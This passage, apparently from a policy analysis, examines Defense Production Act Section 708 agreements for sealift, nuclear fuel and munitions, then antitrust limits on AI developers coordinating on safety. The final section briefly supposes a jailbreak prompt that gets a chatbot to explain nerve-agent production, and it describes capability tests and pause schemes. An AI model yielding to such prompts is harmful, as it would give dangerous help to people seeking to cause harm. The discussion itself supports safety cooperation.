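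But the department cleared VISA two years later without most of those safeguards. The same Assistant Attorney General, Jonathan Kanter, signed both findings. VISA has many more members and ships than the VTA, so it probably poses a greater risk to competition. The department may have been reluctant to disturb an agreement that had operated since 1997, or may have thought the general federal rules on Section 708 already gave it enough control. Either way, the department seems to give renewals less attention than new agreements, and the VTA was legally new because the old one had expired.

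The lack of any reported refusal is also hard to interpret, because the law requires publication only when the Justice Department approves an agreement. An agency that learned informally of an objection could drop or rewrite its proposal without any public notice. The sealift history is consistent with there having been no refusals, since the department cleared both VTA texts and VISA remains in force after more than 25 years.

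The department could publish a more informative notice without revealing military secrets. It could name the less restrictive options it had considered and explain in a paragraph why they would not work. Outsiders currently cannot tell whether it considered any. The notice could also state what members had done since the last renewal.

### The next deadlines

The VTA expires in November 2027. It is unclear whether MARAD has begun to renew it. If the agency keeps the present text, it needs only the two findings and a short notice, like the one it used for VISA in 2019. A revision would take longer. To finish one before the VTA expires, MARAD would have had to publish a draft by about October 2026 at the pace of 2007 and 2008, or by November 2024 at the pace of the last revision.

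Another lapse would have more serious consequences than the one in 2013, because nine subsidized tankers now depend on the agreement. The 2022 text lets operators remain under the terms of an expired VTA, as the subsidy law permits. That could preserve their promise to supply ships but probably not their antitrust defense, because Section 708 sets its own expiry date and makes no exception for operators who choose to stay.

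Section 717 of the Defense Production Act (50 U.S.C. § 4564) ends most of the Act's powers on a fixed date but exempts a few sections, including Section 708. VISA and the VTA can therefore continue even if Congress lets those powers expire.

In 2018 Congress set the temporary powers to expire on September 30, 2025. It has presumably extended them since, because the government was still using them in October 2026. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reported a plan to spend $150 million under the Act to increase gasoline and diesel production. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) criticizes such spending as a way for presidents of both parties to subsidize favored industries.

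The current extension's end date is unclear. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) reports that government funding runs out on December 11, 2026, and that several other federal authorities are due to expire around then. The Act's temporary powers may or may not be among them.

If those powers lapsed, VISA carriers could still meet, plan and use the antitrust defense, and USTRANSCOM could still activate Stages I and II under its contracts. But Stage III relies on the power to allocate ships under Title I of the Act, which is mostly temporary. Without that power, the government would have to depend on the carriers' contracts and volunteers, or requisition ships under a separate law. The temporary powers have lapsed before, in October 1990, during Operation Desert Shield.

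## Have the agreements worked when the military needed ships?

As far as the public record shows, the government has never activated VISA. USTRANSCOM said so in a February 2021 staff article, *Tabletop exercise refines Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement activation process* (Kok, 2021). A year later, MARAD (2022) wrote that VISA carriers "have always volunteered enough capacity" to make activation unnecessary.

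Officials do not seem to have repeated the claim since then, but an activation would be hard to hide. The Secretary of Defense would have to approve it, MARAD would have to notify the antitrust agencies, and shipping lines would have to tell customers that their ships were leaving. In June 2026 the head of MARAD reviewed the sealift programs for a House subcommittee and mentioned no activation (Carmel, *Statement of Captain Stephen M. Carmel*, 2026). There is no public sign of a VTA activation either. The current VTA dates only from November 2022, after nine years with no VTA in force.

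This record is weaker evidence of success than it seems. According to Kok, the Defense Department generally uses government ships first and then seeks commercial volunteers, both U.S.-flag and foreign, before it activates VISA. A foreign ship hired on the open market can therefore make activation unnecessary, just as an offer from a VISA member can.

The word "volunteer" can also mislead, because carriers are paid for the service, and volunteering in a crisis can mean little more than accepting extra work from an existing customer. Many VISA ships already carry military freight under ordinary contracts, in which the military either books space on regular container services or charters whole ships. In early 2021, about 30 commercial and military ships were moving Defense Department freight on any given day.

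### Afghanistan and Iraq

The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq have been VISA's largest test so far. The government activated 19 of its own Ready Reserve Force ships for the operation in Afghanistan and later added 13 more, along with large roll-on/roll-off ships from the Navy's surge fleet, MarineLink reported.

The Army command that handles military freight carried out about 330 vessel operations in one year of the Iraq war. FreightWaves' *SDDC enters third phase of Operation Iraqi Freedom* describes the cargo as the most the Defense Department had moved since the Second World War. Late in 2003, one of the command's generals told executives of the U.S.-flag lines to prepare for 299 more vessel moves between December and June, about 50 a month, according to FreightWaves' *U.S.-flag lines prepare for major military equipment moves to Iraq*.

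Neither count separates government ships from commercial ones, or U.S.-flag ships from foreign ones, so it is unclear how much of the work VISA members did, and how much of that was under contracts they would have held anyway. The cargo did move without an activation, in an operation far larger than any the Defense Department has needed since.

But the conditions were favorable. The military could tell carriers in advance about months of demand, and the ships faced little danger at sea. The general's briefing also needed no antitrust protection, because an official was telling competitors what he wanted to buy, rather than competitors telling each other what they could supply. The VISA planning group met in January 2004 to discuss the same movement of forces. If carriers pooled ships or terminals as a result, that would be good evidence that the agreement helped, but it is unclear whether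 they did.

Even less is known about fuel. Jamian (2006), in a statement for MARAD, reported that two government tankers, the *Chesapeake* and the *Petersburg*, supported the Iraq operation for about 60 days. These ships can pump fuel ashore from up to four miles out and stay in place for up to 180 days if commercial tankers keep refilling them. In 2003 the military seems to have found enough commercial tankers without activating the VTA.

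### The Iran war and ordinary contracts

The 2026 war with Iran strained fuel supply more. Iranian attacks on U.S. bases and nearby infrastructure cut the Navy off from the Middle East logistics hub it had used for 25 years. Taylor's *War on Iran forced U.S. Navy to reinvent at-sea logistics* (2026) reports an account of the response that Robert Hein, director of maritime operations at Military Sealift Command, gave at a trade exposition that April. His command set up what he called a "tanker treadmill," in which commercial tankers sailed in and out of the area continuously to replace the lost fuel depots on shore. It also equipped the tankers to refuel the Navy's supply ships at sea.

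This was the kind of emergency the VTA is meant for, and it came after the agreement's revival. Hein credited close work with industry, saying his command took problems to commercial partners and got solutions back. It is unclear whether any of the tankers belonged to VTA members, or whether the Tanker Requirements Committee helped plan the operation. If most of the tankers were foreign ships on ordinary charters, the old assumption that the military can solve a fuel shortage by hiring ships would have held in another war.

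The government also waived the Jones Act temporarily during the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz. MARAD, which sponsors both agreements, can request such waivers under the VTA, but the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security handled this one themselves. Carmel told Congress that nobody had consulted MARAD, which heard about the waiver only at the end, according to gCaptain's *Maritime Action Plan Takes Center Stage as Congress Reviews MARAD, FMC Budgets*.

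Meanwhile, USTRANSCOM has kept buying dry-cargo shipping by contract. A package that took effect on September 1, 2026, awarded seven operators, including the Maersk group's Farrell Lines, $1.2 billion for short-term charters over five years, with a ceiling of $2.7 billion, according to PortNews' *US military awards $1.2bn ro-ro charter package to seven commercial operators*. Contracts like these let the military add ships quickly without activating an agreement, and they provide the business that makes VISA membership worthwhile for carriers.

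### What the exercises tested

The military regularly tests the ships it owns. In February 2026, for example, the reserve ship *Cape Island* delivered about 340 vehicles, containers and other items to Thailand for the exercise Cobra Gold. Crews normally have five days to bring such a ship out of reduced status, according to DVIDS's *MSC Delivers Gear in Support of Cobra Gold 2026* (2026). A successful voyage shows that the government can crew and sail its own ship, but not whether a container line would pull one out of the Pacific trade on short notice.

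The military also charters commercial ships for exercises. During the summer 2026 naval exercise RIMPAC, the chartered tanker *Torm Thor* supplied nearly four million gallons of fuel to Navy supply ships off Hawaii, according to EIN Presswire's *MSC Ships Complete Logistics Support During RIMPAC 2026* (2026). This tested refueling at sea, but not whether companies would provide ships under the VTA in an emergency, because the Navy had hired the tanker beforehand.

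Tests of VISA itself have been discussion exercises. In January 2021, more than 80 people from the military, MARAD, the carriers and the maritime unions spent five hours online talking through an activation. Officials presented a step-by-step guide covering peacetime, each stage of activation and the return to commercial service, and asked the carriers for comments. The carriers wanted clearer wording in some provisions and more contact with the government during an activation. The group also considered adding port operations to future exercises.

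VISA had been in place since 1997, but officials wrote the guide only after a 2018 exercise, Turbo Challenge, because government and industry had realized they needed a clearer idea of what activation would involve. For about two decades, the agreement had legal terms and war plans but no shared instructions for activating it. The 2021 exercise probably fixed some of that, but no ship moved, so it could not show how long a carrier would take to unload its commercial cargo and reach a military port.

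Carmel told Congress that it had been "many years" since an analysis like Nifty Nugget, a 1978 exercise that tested the whole transport system by simulating a sudden mobilization for war in Europe. USTRANSCOM has completed narrower studies, including two assessments of whether regional commands could get the fuel their plans call for.

### How many ships and sailors are missing

War plans depend on VISA more for resupply than for the first movement of troops' equipment. General Randall Reed, the head of USTRANSCOM, told the Senate that VISA, if activated, would provide nearly 20 percent of the dry-cargo capacity for moving forces to a war and over 95 percent of the seaborne capacity for supplying them afterward (*Statement of General Randall Reed*, 2026). These are planning figures, based on the assumption that members deliver what they have promised.

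Reed acknowledged "growing capacity shortfalls" in sealift but did not quantify them. Fourteen reserve ships retired in fiscal years 2025 and 2026, and another 11 are due to follow between 2027 and 2031. For now, former Army supply ships have replaced much of the lost space, providing nearly two million square feet. The government has also bought seven of the 12 used ships Congress authorized. *Merchant Marine*, a Navy League publication, puts the surge fleet at 48 ships, down from 61 in 2021. The league lobbies for more ships, but its count is consistent with the retirements Reed described.

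A smaller government fleet makes VISA more important, because the military would run out of its own ships sooner. But the commercial fleet has shrunk too, from 199 U.S.-flag ships in international trade in 1990 to 82 in 2017, according to GAO. VISA also doesn't meet some needs. In 2022, MARAD noted that no ship in the program could carry other ships, a capability the military might need to recover damaged vessels.

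The tanker shortage is the easiest to measure. MARAD estimated in 2022 that the Defense Department needs more than 85 product tankers to sustain a long, major war. Reed counted 18 in the VTA in March 2026. MARAD's fleet list for April shows only 14, perhaps because it leaves out tug-and-barge units. Adding all 44 Jones Act tankers that MARAD considers militarily useful to the 18 would bring the total to 62, so the military would still need allied or foreign ships. Those 44 tankers also supply fuel to American civilians.

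MARAD has asked Congress for $167.6 million to double the Tanker Security Program from 10 ships to 20. Carmel called this risky because there is barely enough cargo for the existing 10. U.S. law requires the military to buy many goods from American suppliers, which creates cargo for dry-cargo ships sailing from the United States. Fuel is exempt, so the military can buy it near where it will be used, which leaves U.S.-flag tankers with less to carry.

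Crews may be a tighter limit than ships. A 2018 report to Congress found a shortage of more than 1,800 licensed mariners if the reserve and commercial fleets had to operate together for over six months, according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute. The estimate assumed that every qualified mariner would report for duty and that none would be killed or injured. *Merchant Marine* claims that the shortage has since worsened because experienced mariners retired after the pandemic.

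The shortage affects VISA directly, because many of the people who would crew the reserve ships in an emergency work on the commercial fleet in peacetime. If they leave for the reserve ships in the first weeks, the carriers have fewer people to sail the ships they have promised for resupply. VISA obliges carriers to provide ships but does not increase the number of mariners. Carmel (2025), in *Democratic Questions for the Record*, argued that the problem is built into the system, because a country with enough mariners to crew its reserve fleet at short notice has more than normal trade can employ, and the extra mariners will find other work.

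### Why have carriers always volunteered?

Supporters of VISA can argue that it works best when it does not have to be activated, because the agreement makes volunteers reliable. Carriers have already discussed what the military needs and signed contracts that set much of the price, so they can respond quickly. They also know that they cannot refuse forever. Joining is voluntary, but MARAD tells applicants that taking part in an activation is mandatory for the ships they enroll. A carrier that expects USTRANSCOM to activate Stage I next week if it gets too few offers might as well offer a ship now, when it can choose which one to send and get credit toward its commitment.

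Subsidies and military cargo may explain carriers' participation better than the agreements do. Carmel testified that without the Maritime Security Program, operators would probably move their ships to foreign flags. In 2018, MARAD estimated that a U.S.-flag ship cost $6.2 million to $6.5 million more a year to run than a foreign-flag one, while the program's subsidy had risen to $4.99 million, according to WorkBoat's *GAO says U.S. flag fleet in danger from rising costs, fewer mariners*. Carriers had to find the remaining $1.2 million to $1.5 million per ship elsewhere. Several told GAO that they relied on federal cargo because commercial freight rates were too low, as The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Flag Fleet Faces Higher Costs, Fewer Cargoes* reported. Carriers in that position have a strong reason to carry military freight even without the agreements' planning committees.

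The charter market's response in the 1990–91 Gulf War and the VTA's long lapse both support the skeptic's view, but neither is conclusive. Planning might have made the Gulf War deployment less chaotic, and no war during the lapse was large enough to strain the tanker market.

The best test would be to look at how carriers behaved when money and the agreement pulled in different directions.

| What to compare | If planning and possible activation matter | If subsidies and cargo matter |
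|---|---|---|
| Offers to the military when commercial rates are very high | Members still offer enough ships | Offers fall unless the military pays more |
| Unsubsidized members that carry little military cargo | They volunteer about as readily as other members | They seldom volunteer |
| Members and similar non-members | Members respond faster or offer more | Both respond according to the price |
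| Tanker charters before and after the VTA returned in November 2022 | Supply improves once planning resumes | Supply improves only after subsidies begin in July 2023 |

USTRANSCOM should have most of this information, including which carriers it asked for ships, what they offered, how quickly they replied and what they charged. Records from the 2021 container boom would be especially useful, because carriers could then earn several times the normal rate from commercial customers. If VISA members kept offering ships at their contract prices during the boom, the agreement probably had some effect.

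Comparing members with non-members is harder. In 2014, more than 90 percent of the U.S.-flag ships that could carry military supplies were in VISA, according to MarineLink's *MARAD Extends Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement*. By April 2026, only three dry-cargo ships were outside it, excluding small coastal freighters and a laid-up ship. Many more tankers are outside the VTA, but nearly all of them work in the domestic trade protected by the Jones Act, so their owners' behavior would reflect that law more than the agreement. There is no good evidence that non-members have behaved differently in a crisis.

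The known evidence favors the skeptic's explanation of why the ships are available. Money keeps them under the U.S. flag, and the same companies compete for military freight every day. VISA's contracts may add some assurance for a war in which that freight becomes dangerous or unprofitable to carry, but no operation since 1997 has tested them under those conditions. The case for joint planning, the part that needs antitrust protection, is even weaker. Nobody has published an example of a real operation in which carriers moved cargo faster because they had planned together.

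### Has joint planning harmed competition?

The military pays more to use U.S.-flag ships, but that was true before VISA. GAO's *Maritime Industry* (1994) estimated that the laws reserving government cargo for U.S.-flag ships cost federal agencies an extra $578 million a year from 1989 to 1993. The high price of American shipping is therefore not evidence that VISA meetings raised it. A better test would be whether the gap between U.S. and foreign rates grew more after 1997 than the gap in operating costs did, and whether the rate gap grew most on routes where VISA members met often.

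Outsiders would struggle to run that test because MARAD has not published figures since 2013 on the share of government cargo that U.S.-flag ships carry, according to GAO's *Maritime Administration* (2022). Freight rates in individual contracts are also usually confidential.

Members get priority for military cargo, which puts carriers that stay out at a disadvantage. But any qualified operator can enroll at any time, with no limit on the number of ships, so existing members cannot easily shut out a competitor. A new company might still find it costly to commit half its fleet before it has won any military business.

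Complaints that VISA members used their meetings to raise rates or divide customers are hard to find. Allegations made to the Defense Department's hotline did lead to an audit of how the military uses commercial ships, but it concerned the buyer's conduct rather than collusion among carriers. *United States Transportation Command Compliance with DoD Policy*, by Jolliffe, Mehlman and colleagues, examined whether USTRANSCOM was following the department's policies on commercial transport in wartime and whether those policies were cost-effective.

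The carriers complain mostly about getting too little cargo. Carmel blamed weak enforcement, agencies that evade the cargo laws, and conflicting priorities between the Ready Reserve Force and the subsidized fleet. Any control carriers gained through VISA over the market for military freight was not enough to keep their ships full, but they could still have overcharged for the cargo they did carry.

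In 2011 and 2012, Horizon Lines and Crowley Liner Services, both of which were in VISA, pleaded guilty along with Sea Star Line to fixing freight rates between the mainland and Puerto Rico during the previous decade. Nothing public connects the conspiracy to VISA meetings, and prosecutors examining how the companies communicated would have had a chance to notice a connection. But the case shows that some of the carriers in VISA's planning sessions were willing to collude on a domestic route with few competitors.

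The lack of complaints is weak evidence that planning has done no harm. A shipper in Honolulu whose rates went up would not know what carriers had said in a classified meeting, and the Defense Department, which attends the meetings, might hesitate to accuse companies it depends on. The Justice Department could check by comparing the transcripts with members' later prices and sailings, but it is unclear whether it ever has.

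## Is Section 708 now used for standing agreements outside shipping?

Section 708 is now used for a standing agreement outside shipping, but so far only in the nuclear fuel industry. The Department of Energy (DOE) sponsors the agreement among companies that produce and use nuclear fuel, and the Justice Department first cleared it in December 2025. Since June 2026 the Defense Department has had authority to arrange agreements among munitions manufacturers, but it is unclear whether it has drafted one. After the munitions decision, Mondaq counted only these two uses of Section 708 in President Trump's second term. The government's 2020 medical-supply agreement was a response to the COVID-19 emergency, although FEMA gave it a five-year term.

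### Why the Energy Department formed a nuclear consortium

In Executive Order 14302, signed on May 23, 2025, Trump told the Secretary of Energy to seek voluntary agreements with nuclear companies under Section 708. The Department of Energy says the United States does not have enough domestic nuclear fuel to meet projected demand. In the department's *Energy Department to Establish New Consortium for Nuclear Fuel Supply Chain*, Mike Goff, then the acting head of its nuclear office, said gaps in the industry left the country "heavily dependent on foreign sources of enriched uranium."

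Most of this fuel will go to civilian power stations, so the link to defense is looser than in sealift. The Department of Energy's *DOE DPA Consortium FAQ* (2025) argues that energy security is national security and cites Trump's declaration of an energy emergency. The Defense Production Act itself provides a firmer legal basis, because its definition of national defense includes energy production.

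DOE moved quickly. It issued rules in August 2025, held the first public meeting on October 23 and published a draft agreement on November 17, with one week for comments. The Justice Department made its finding on competition on December 12, less than seven months after the executive order. The current VTA took almost three years to get from a published draft to that finding.

Any U.S. company that actively supplies or buys nuclear fuel can apply, even if its ultimate owner is foreign. Membership is free, but DOE's nuclear office must approve each applicant. Only companies in the industry can be participants, but committees can invite outside experts as observers. By April 2026 the consortium had representatives from more than 90 companies, according to the Department of Energy (2026).

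The members include buyers and sellers. Advisor Perspectives' *The Consortium Fueling the Nuclear Renaissance* names the fuel suppliers Cameco and Centrus, the reactor developers Oklo and NuScale, and the power companies Constellation and Vistra among those that have signed. Members have only the defense that Section 708 gives to carriers, not the "direct antitrust immunity" that the article claims. The article comes from a firm that licenses a nuclear stock index.

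### How the consortium divides the work

The agreement covers the whole fuel supply chain. Mills extract uranium from ore, conversion plants turn it into a gas, and enrichment plants raise its share of uranium-235, the isotope that powers most reactors. Deconversion turns the gas back into a solid, which fabricators make into fuel. Recycling and reprocessing recover usable material from spent fuel.

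At first, DOE planned a separate committee and plan of action for each step, as the Department of Energy (2025) told companies at an information session. A revised agreement, which the Justice Department cleared in April 2026, replaced these with three plans, each with a committee and three subcommittees:

- Material Sufficiency covers mining and milling, conversion, and enrichment.
- Market-Integrated Fuel Utilization covers fabrication and deconversion, recycling and reprocessing, and reactors.
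- Human Mobilization covers workforce development, the supply chain, and economics and finance.

Each company signs the general agreement, and the plans of action set out any activities and commitments. DOE's announced goals for 2033 include a secure, cost-competitive domestic fuel supply and faster deployment of advanced reactors. The consortium is to work toward them in 60-day "sprints." It is unclear what individual companies have promised.

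DOE told companies that industry would have to drive the committees' work. An official would normally chair each committee, but companies could help lead subcommittees and working groups. In the sealift agreements, MARAD and USTRANSCOM co-chair every working group, and USTRANSCOM usually brings a military requirement for the carriers to meet. The nuclear companies have more room to decide what to discuss.

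### What the Justice Department approved

The Justice Department has published three findings on the consortium in the Federal Register. The first, published on December 19, 2025, cleared the original agreement. The other two, published on April 23, 2026, covered the revised agreement and the plans of action. Each time, the department concluded that nothing less anticompetitive could reasonably achieve the purpose.

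These notices are more informative than the sealift ones because the April pair list the committees and their subjects, but they still give no reasons. All three misstate the executive order's title and call the agreement by the name of DOE's regulations. They also describe the consortium's discussions as being about managing spent fuel, although most of the supply chain they list is for making new fuel.

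The notices also list the Uranium Fuel Infrastructure Resilience Mechanism as part of the supply chain but do not explain what it is. None of the nine subcommittees has that name. The omission matters because a mechanism for holding uranium reserves would raise different competition questions from one for repairing plants.

The change of structure also deserved some explanation, but the notices do not compare the two designs. In December the department found that no less anticompetitive agreement would work, and four months later it made the same finding about an agreement with a different structure. Both findings could be right, because the two versions might pose similar risks. But a single plan for miners, converters and enrichers could spread information more widely than separate plans would, unless the subcommittees keep their discussions apart.

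When the Department of Justice announced the April approvals, it promised to lead continued monitoring of the consortium, working with the FTC and DOE. It did not say in the announcement how often officials would check or what they would look for. A department lawyer at each meeting would be a much stronger safeguard than occasional checks of the records.

### The risk in sharing investment plans

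There is a reasonable case for letting these companies talk. A company considering an enrichment plant wants to know that converters can supply it and that reactor operators will buy the fuel. Converters and reactor operators need similar information about enrichment. If converters planned enough capacity for 60 reactor refuelings a year and enrichers planned enough for 90, a third of the enrichment capacity would sit idle unless imports filled the gap. By sharing their plans, the companies could find the mismatch before spending money on the extra capacity.

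In the same conversation, two enrichers would learn how much each planned to build. Either could then build less, expecting the other to do the same, and both would benefit from higher prices. Power companies taking part might object, which is some protection, but their own customers would not be there. Sealift planning has a similar problem with spare capacity, but an investment plan can affect prices for much longer because a plant runs for decades.

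DOE could collect each company's plans privately and publish only the totals. That would reveal the mismatch without showing who planned what, except at steps with only two or three companies. Even there, DOE could tell the industry that it expected a shortage of conversion capacity.

Companies saw the antitrust problem early. One asked DOE whether the consortium was meant to let members share prices. Without ruling this out, DOE replied that Section 708 permits "some sharing of information" where necessary, that each plan would have to define its activities properly, and that companies should get their own legal advice.

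The consortium's own rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under the Defense Production Act* (2025), largely repeat the general Section 708 rules, including those on federal attendance and record keeping. They also require antitrust officials to attend the meetings where companies develop an agreement.

The November draft had further safeguards. Haynes Boone's law-firm alert *The DOE's Proposed Nuclear Fuel Cycle Consortium* (2025) describes supervised data sharing and limits on direct exchanges between participants, much like the VTA's rule. Rorie's *DOE releases draft agreement for nuclear fuel cycle consortium* (2025) reports that the draft also put the Justice Department and the FTC on a steering committee with industry. It is unclear whether both provisions survived the revision.

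As with VISA, the public may not learn much from the meetings. In an April 2026 notice, the Energy Department disclosed a series of closed meetings on carrying out the agreement. It had closed them because they were likely to reveal trade secrets and confidential commercial information. That is a fair reason to keep the public out, but it also means competitors were probably discussing sensitive matters.

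### The munitions initiative

Trump took the first step toward a munitions agreement on June 11, 2026, while the war with Iran was adding to concern about weapons stockpiles. In Presidential Determination No. 2026-15, published in the Federal Register (2026), he found that "systemic constraints in the munitions industrial base" might pose a direct threat to national defense. He cited limited production capacity, fragile supply chains, long waits for parts and related bottlenecks, which he said might impair the country's ability to produce and expand its supply of munitions, missiles and other equipment.

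The determination makes the Defense Department the sponsor, but the department still needs the Attorney General's approval before it consults companies. The determination names no manufacturers, sets no deadline and does not list the topics companies may discuss. ExecutiveGov reports that Cadenazzi, a Pentagon official, has mentioned workforce development, engineering, materials and electronics. Companies will probably share information about their supply chains and plan joint responses to shortages, according to Mondaq.

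For example, two missile makers might need the same scarce rocket motor, and each might order more than it needs in case the supplier runs short. The supplier couldn't tell how much of the demand was real, so it wouldn't know whether to build another production line. If all three companies discussed how many motors the missile makers actually needed, the supplier could plan properly. But each missile maker would also learn how many missiles its rival expected to build, which could help it decide what to bid for the next contract.

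The Defense Department might be able to solve this problem without an agreement. It buys the missiles, so it can ask each manufacturer for its needs and pass a combined forecast to the supplier. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Taps Defense Act to Boost Stockpiles Worn by Iran War* (2026) pointed out that the determination did not explain what agreements would add to the government's existing work with contractors such as Lockheed Martin and RTX. An agreement would probably help because the department knows much less about the smaller companies several steps down the supply chain, which have no contract with it.

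It is unclear how far the department had got by early October 2026. It would have to consult companies, draft an agreement and get it cleared before anyone had a defense for carrying it out. At the nuclear consortium's pace, the Justice Department would clear a munitions agreement around the end of 2026 and the first plans of action in May 2027. Until then, manufacturers that coordinate on their own take the usual antitrust risk.

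### How the new agreements differ from sealift

| | VISA and the VTA | Nuclear consortium | Munitions initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | MARAD, with USTRANSCOM as the customer | DOE | Defense Department |
| Members | Shipping companies | Companies that supply or buy nuclear fuel | Munitions manufacturers and suppliers, not yet named |
| Commitments | Ships and related services on call | Left to the plans of action | None yet |
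| Government purchasing | Military contracts, with priority for members | Membership brings no funds; separate support is possible | The sponsor is also the main customer |
| Information controls | Officials run the forums; the VTA also limits direct exchange | Federal attendance and five-year records; the draft limited direct exchange | Section 708's requirements apply; no specific terms yet |
| Duration | Five years, renewable | Five years, renewable | Up to five years once in effect, renewable |

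The main addition is that Section 708 now covers building up an industry, without requiring anyone to hold assets ready for the military. A carrier in VISA knows how much capacity it owes and when USTRANSCOM can demand it, whereas a uranium converter can join the consortium, attend every meeting and decide not to build a plant. DOE could write firm commitments into a plan of action, but the agreement does not depend on them as VISA does.

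The new agreements also have no standby period. VISA carriers can plan in peacetime, but they can put a Carrier Coordination Agreement into effect only after activation or a call for volunteers. Nuclear companies can carry out a plan of action as soon as it takes effect. Their antitrust defense therefore covers continuous cooperation in an ordinary commercial market, possibly for years. Officials have far more to supervise than they would with an occasional planning exercise.

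The focus on production is new compared with sealift, but Section 708 was already used for production during the Korean War, when a committee helped Boeing, Douglas and Lockheed build the B-47. The nuclear consortium is much broader than that committee because it covers an entire supply chain and includes the customers.

Government money may matter as much here as it does for shipping. DOE gives members no funds for joining, and they pay their own expenses. However, the executive order allows DOE to offer procurement support, forward contracts or guarantees, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE-NE’s newest fuel consortium includes defense from antitrust laws*. A forward contract would commit a buyer to fuel before it is produced, which could persuade a company to build a plant when meetings alone would not. If new plants are built, it will be hard to tell how much the consortium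 contributed.

All these agreements are meant to increase or secure the supply of something the government thinks the country needs, whether ships, fuel or missiles. That makes them easier to reconcile with antitrust law, which is chiefly aimed at competitors who restrict output and raise prices. Members might still use the meetings to do that, but it would go against the agreement's purpose. None of these agreements has called for companies to produce less or delay a product.

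## What do AI developers want to coordinate on, and what does antitrust law allow now?

Some AI developers want to agree to develop or release their products more slowly. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked the U.S. government for an antitrust waiver so that rival developers could discuss such an agreement. Developers also want to share technical information about incidents and weaknesses, and to test one another's models before release. Those activities carry much less legal risk because they have less effect on what companies sell and when.

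### Sharing information and testing models

Suppose a developer finds that a prompt gets its chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent. Rival chatbots may have the same weakness. The developer can describe the prompt and its own fix to rivals without mentioning prices, customers or future products.

Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that this kind of sharing is unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. If someone sued, a court would probably apply the rule of reason and could well uphold the arrangement. The risk grows if companies also exchange release dates or pricing plans.

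Developers still share less than they could. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, runs an information-sharing program. But the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that antitrust concerns had kept members from discussing how to counter distillation, in which one company trains a model on the output of another company's model. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites his testimony as evidence that legal fears prevent useful cooperation, but acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also play a part. Its writers advised on a bill to protect such discussions. Distillation is also a difficult example, because blocking it protects the companies' sales as well as the public.

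Joint testing is somewhat riskier. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, but only those already on sale. Felstead suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) they may have avoided unreleased models for fear of regulators. A company that tests a rival's unreleased model learns what the model can do and roughly when it will go on sale, and could adjust its own plans. An independent tester could reduce this risk by telling each company only about its own model.

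Common standards for passing a test can also harm competition. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company that helps set the standard can influence whether a rival's model reaches the market. A small developer might fail because its model is dangerous, or because its larger rivals chose a test it could not afford to run.

### Why agreed limits on pace are riskier

An agreement to release models later has the form of an agreement to restrict output, which courts ordinarily condemn per se. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that even a court applying the rule of reason might refuse to count safety as a justification. The warning is based on *National Society of Professional Engineers*, in which engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding on safety grounds. The Supreme Court called that defense "a frontal assault on the basic policy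 of the Sherman Act," which assumes that competition produces better results.

Developers who say competition is making AI dangerous would be making much the same argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with them, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not parties to any sale. But the difference is mainly one of scale, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who did not hire the engineer. Information sharing and joint testing are easier to defend, because the companies can say these practices make products safer while competition continues.

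### The Alaga–Schuett scheme

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a detailed scheme for a joint pause in 2023. Felstead describes five steps:

1. Testers check the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it. The developer also stops work on similar models and withholds related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and stop developing and deploying similar models too.
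4. Developers analyze the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

For example, one developer's model might fail a test because it can break into bank networks without human help. Two rivals would then have to stop work on similar models, even if those had not failed. Their customers would wait longer for an upgrade because of a competitor's test result, which is why the third step causes most of the antitrust difficulty.

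Alaga and Schuett offered four versions of the scheme, which differ in what obliges a developer to pause.

| Version | What obliges a developer to pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing except public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Mutual auditor | A separate contract between each developer and the same auditor | Substantial, but easier to defend |
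| Pausing agreement | A contract among the developers | High, with possible per se treatment |
| Pausing requirements | A law or regulation | No violation, because the developers are obeying the law |

The mutual auditor is meant to give developers the benefits of an agreement without rivals signing one with each other. It may not work, because courts can find that competitors conspired even if they dealt only with a middleman, as long as each joined on the understanding that the others would. Felstead sees a possible defense in cases on industries such as college sports, where the product cannot exist unless competitors agree on some rules. An independent auditor and objective tests would strengthen that defense. The comparison is weak, though, because developers already sell advanced models without such rules.

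Voluntary pausing is legally the safest option but probably the least effective. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, called for a six-month pause, and no developer paused. Each needed confidence that the others would pause too. Felstead points out that commitments, notification, verification and penalties would provide that confidence, but would also help a plaintiff prove an agreement existed.

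### The request for a waiver

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei proposed three steps, which the law firm Holland & Knight summarizes. First, developers would give independent evaluators ongoing access to their systems, much as bank supervisors work inside large banks. Anthropic committed to this step on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on development. Third, governments, including undemocratic ones, would coordinate worldwide.

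The second step raises most of the antitrust questions. Developers might agree that a model able to exploit software flaws at a certain rate must pass particular safety checks before they develop it further. They might also agree to restrict the computing power used in training, the design of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI.

Amodei wrote that the government would not have to take part in these discussions but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations," according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). If the waiver covered only conversations, the developers could discuss a limit on computing power but would still risk a lawsuit if they adopted one. The agencies could promise not to sue, but Congress would have to act to stop private plaintiffs and states from suing, unless an existing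 law such as Section 708 applied.

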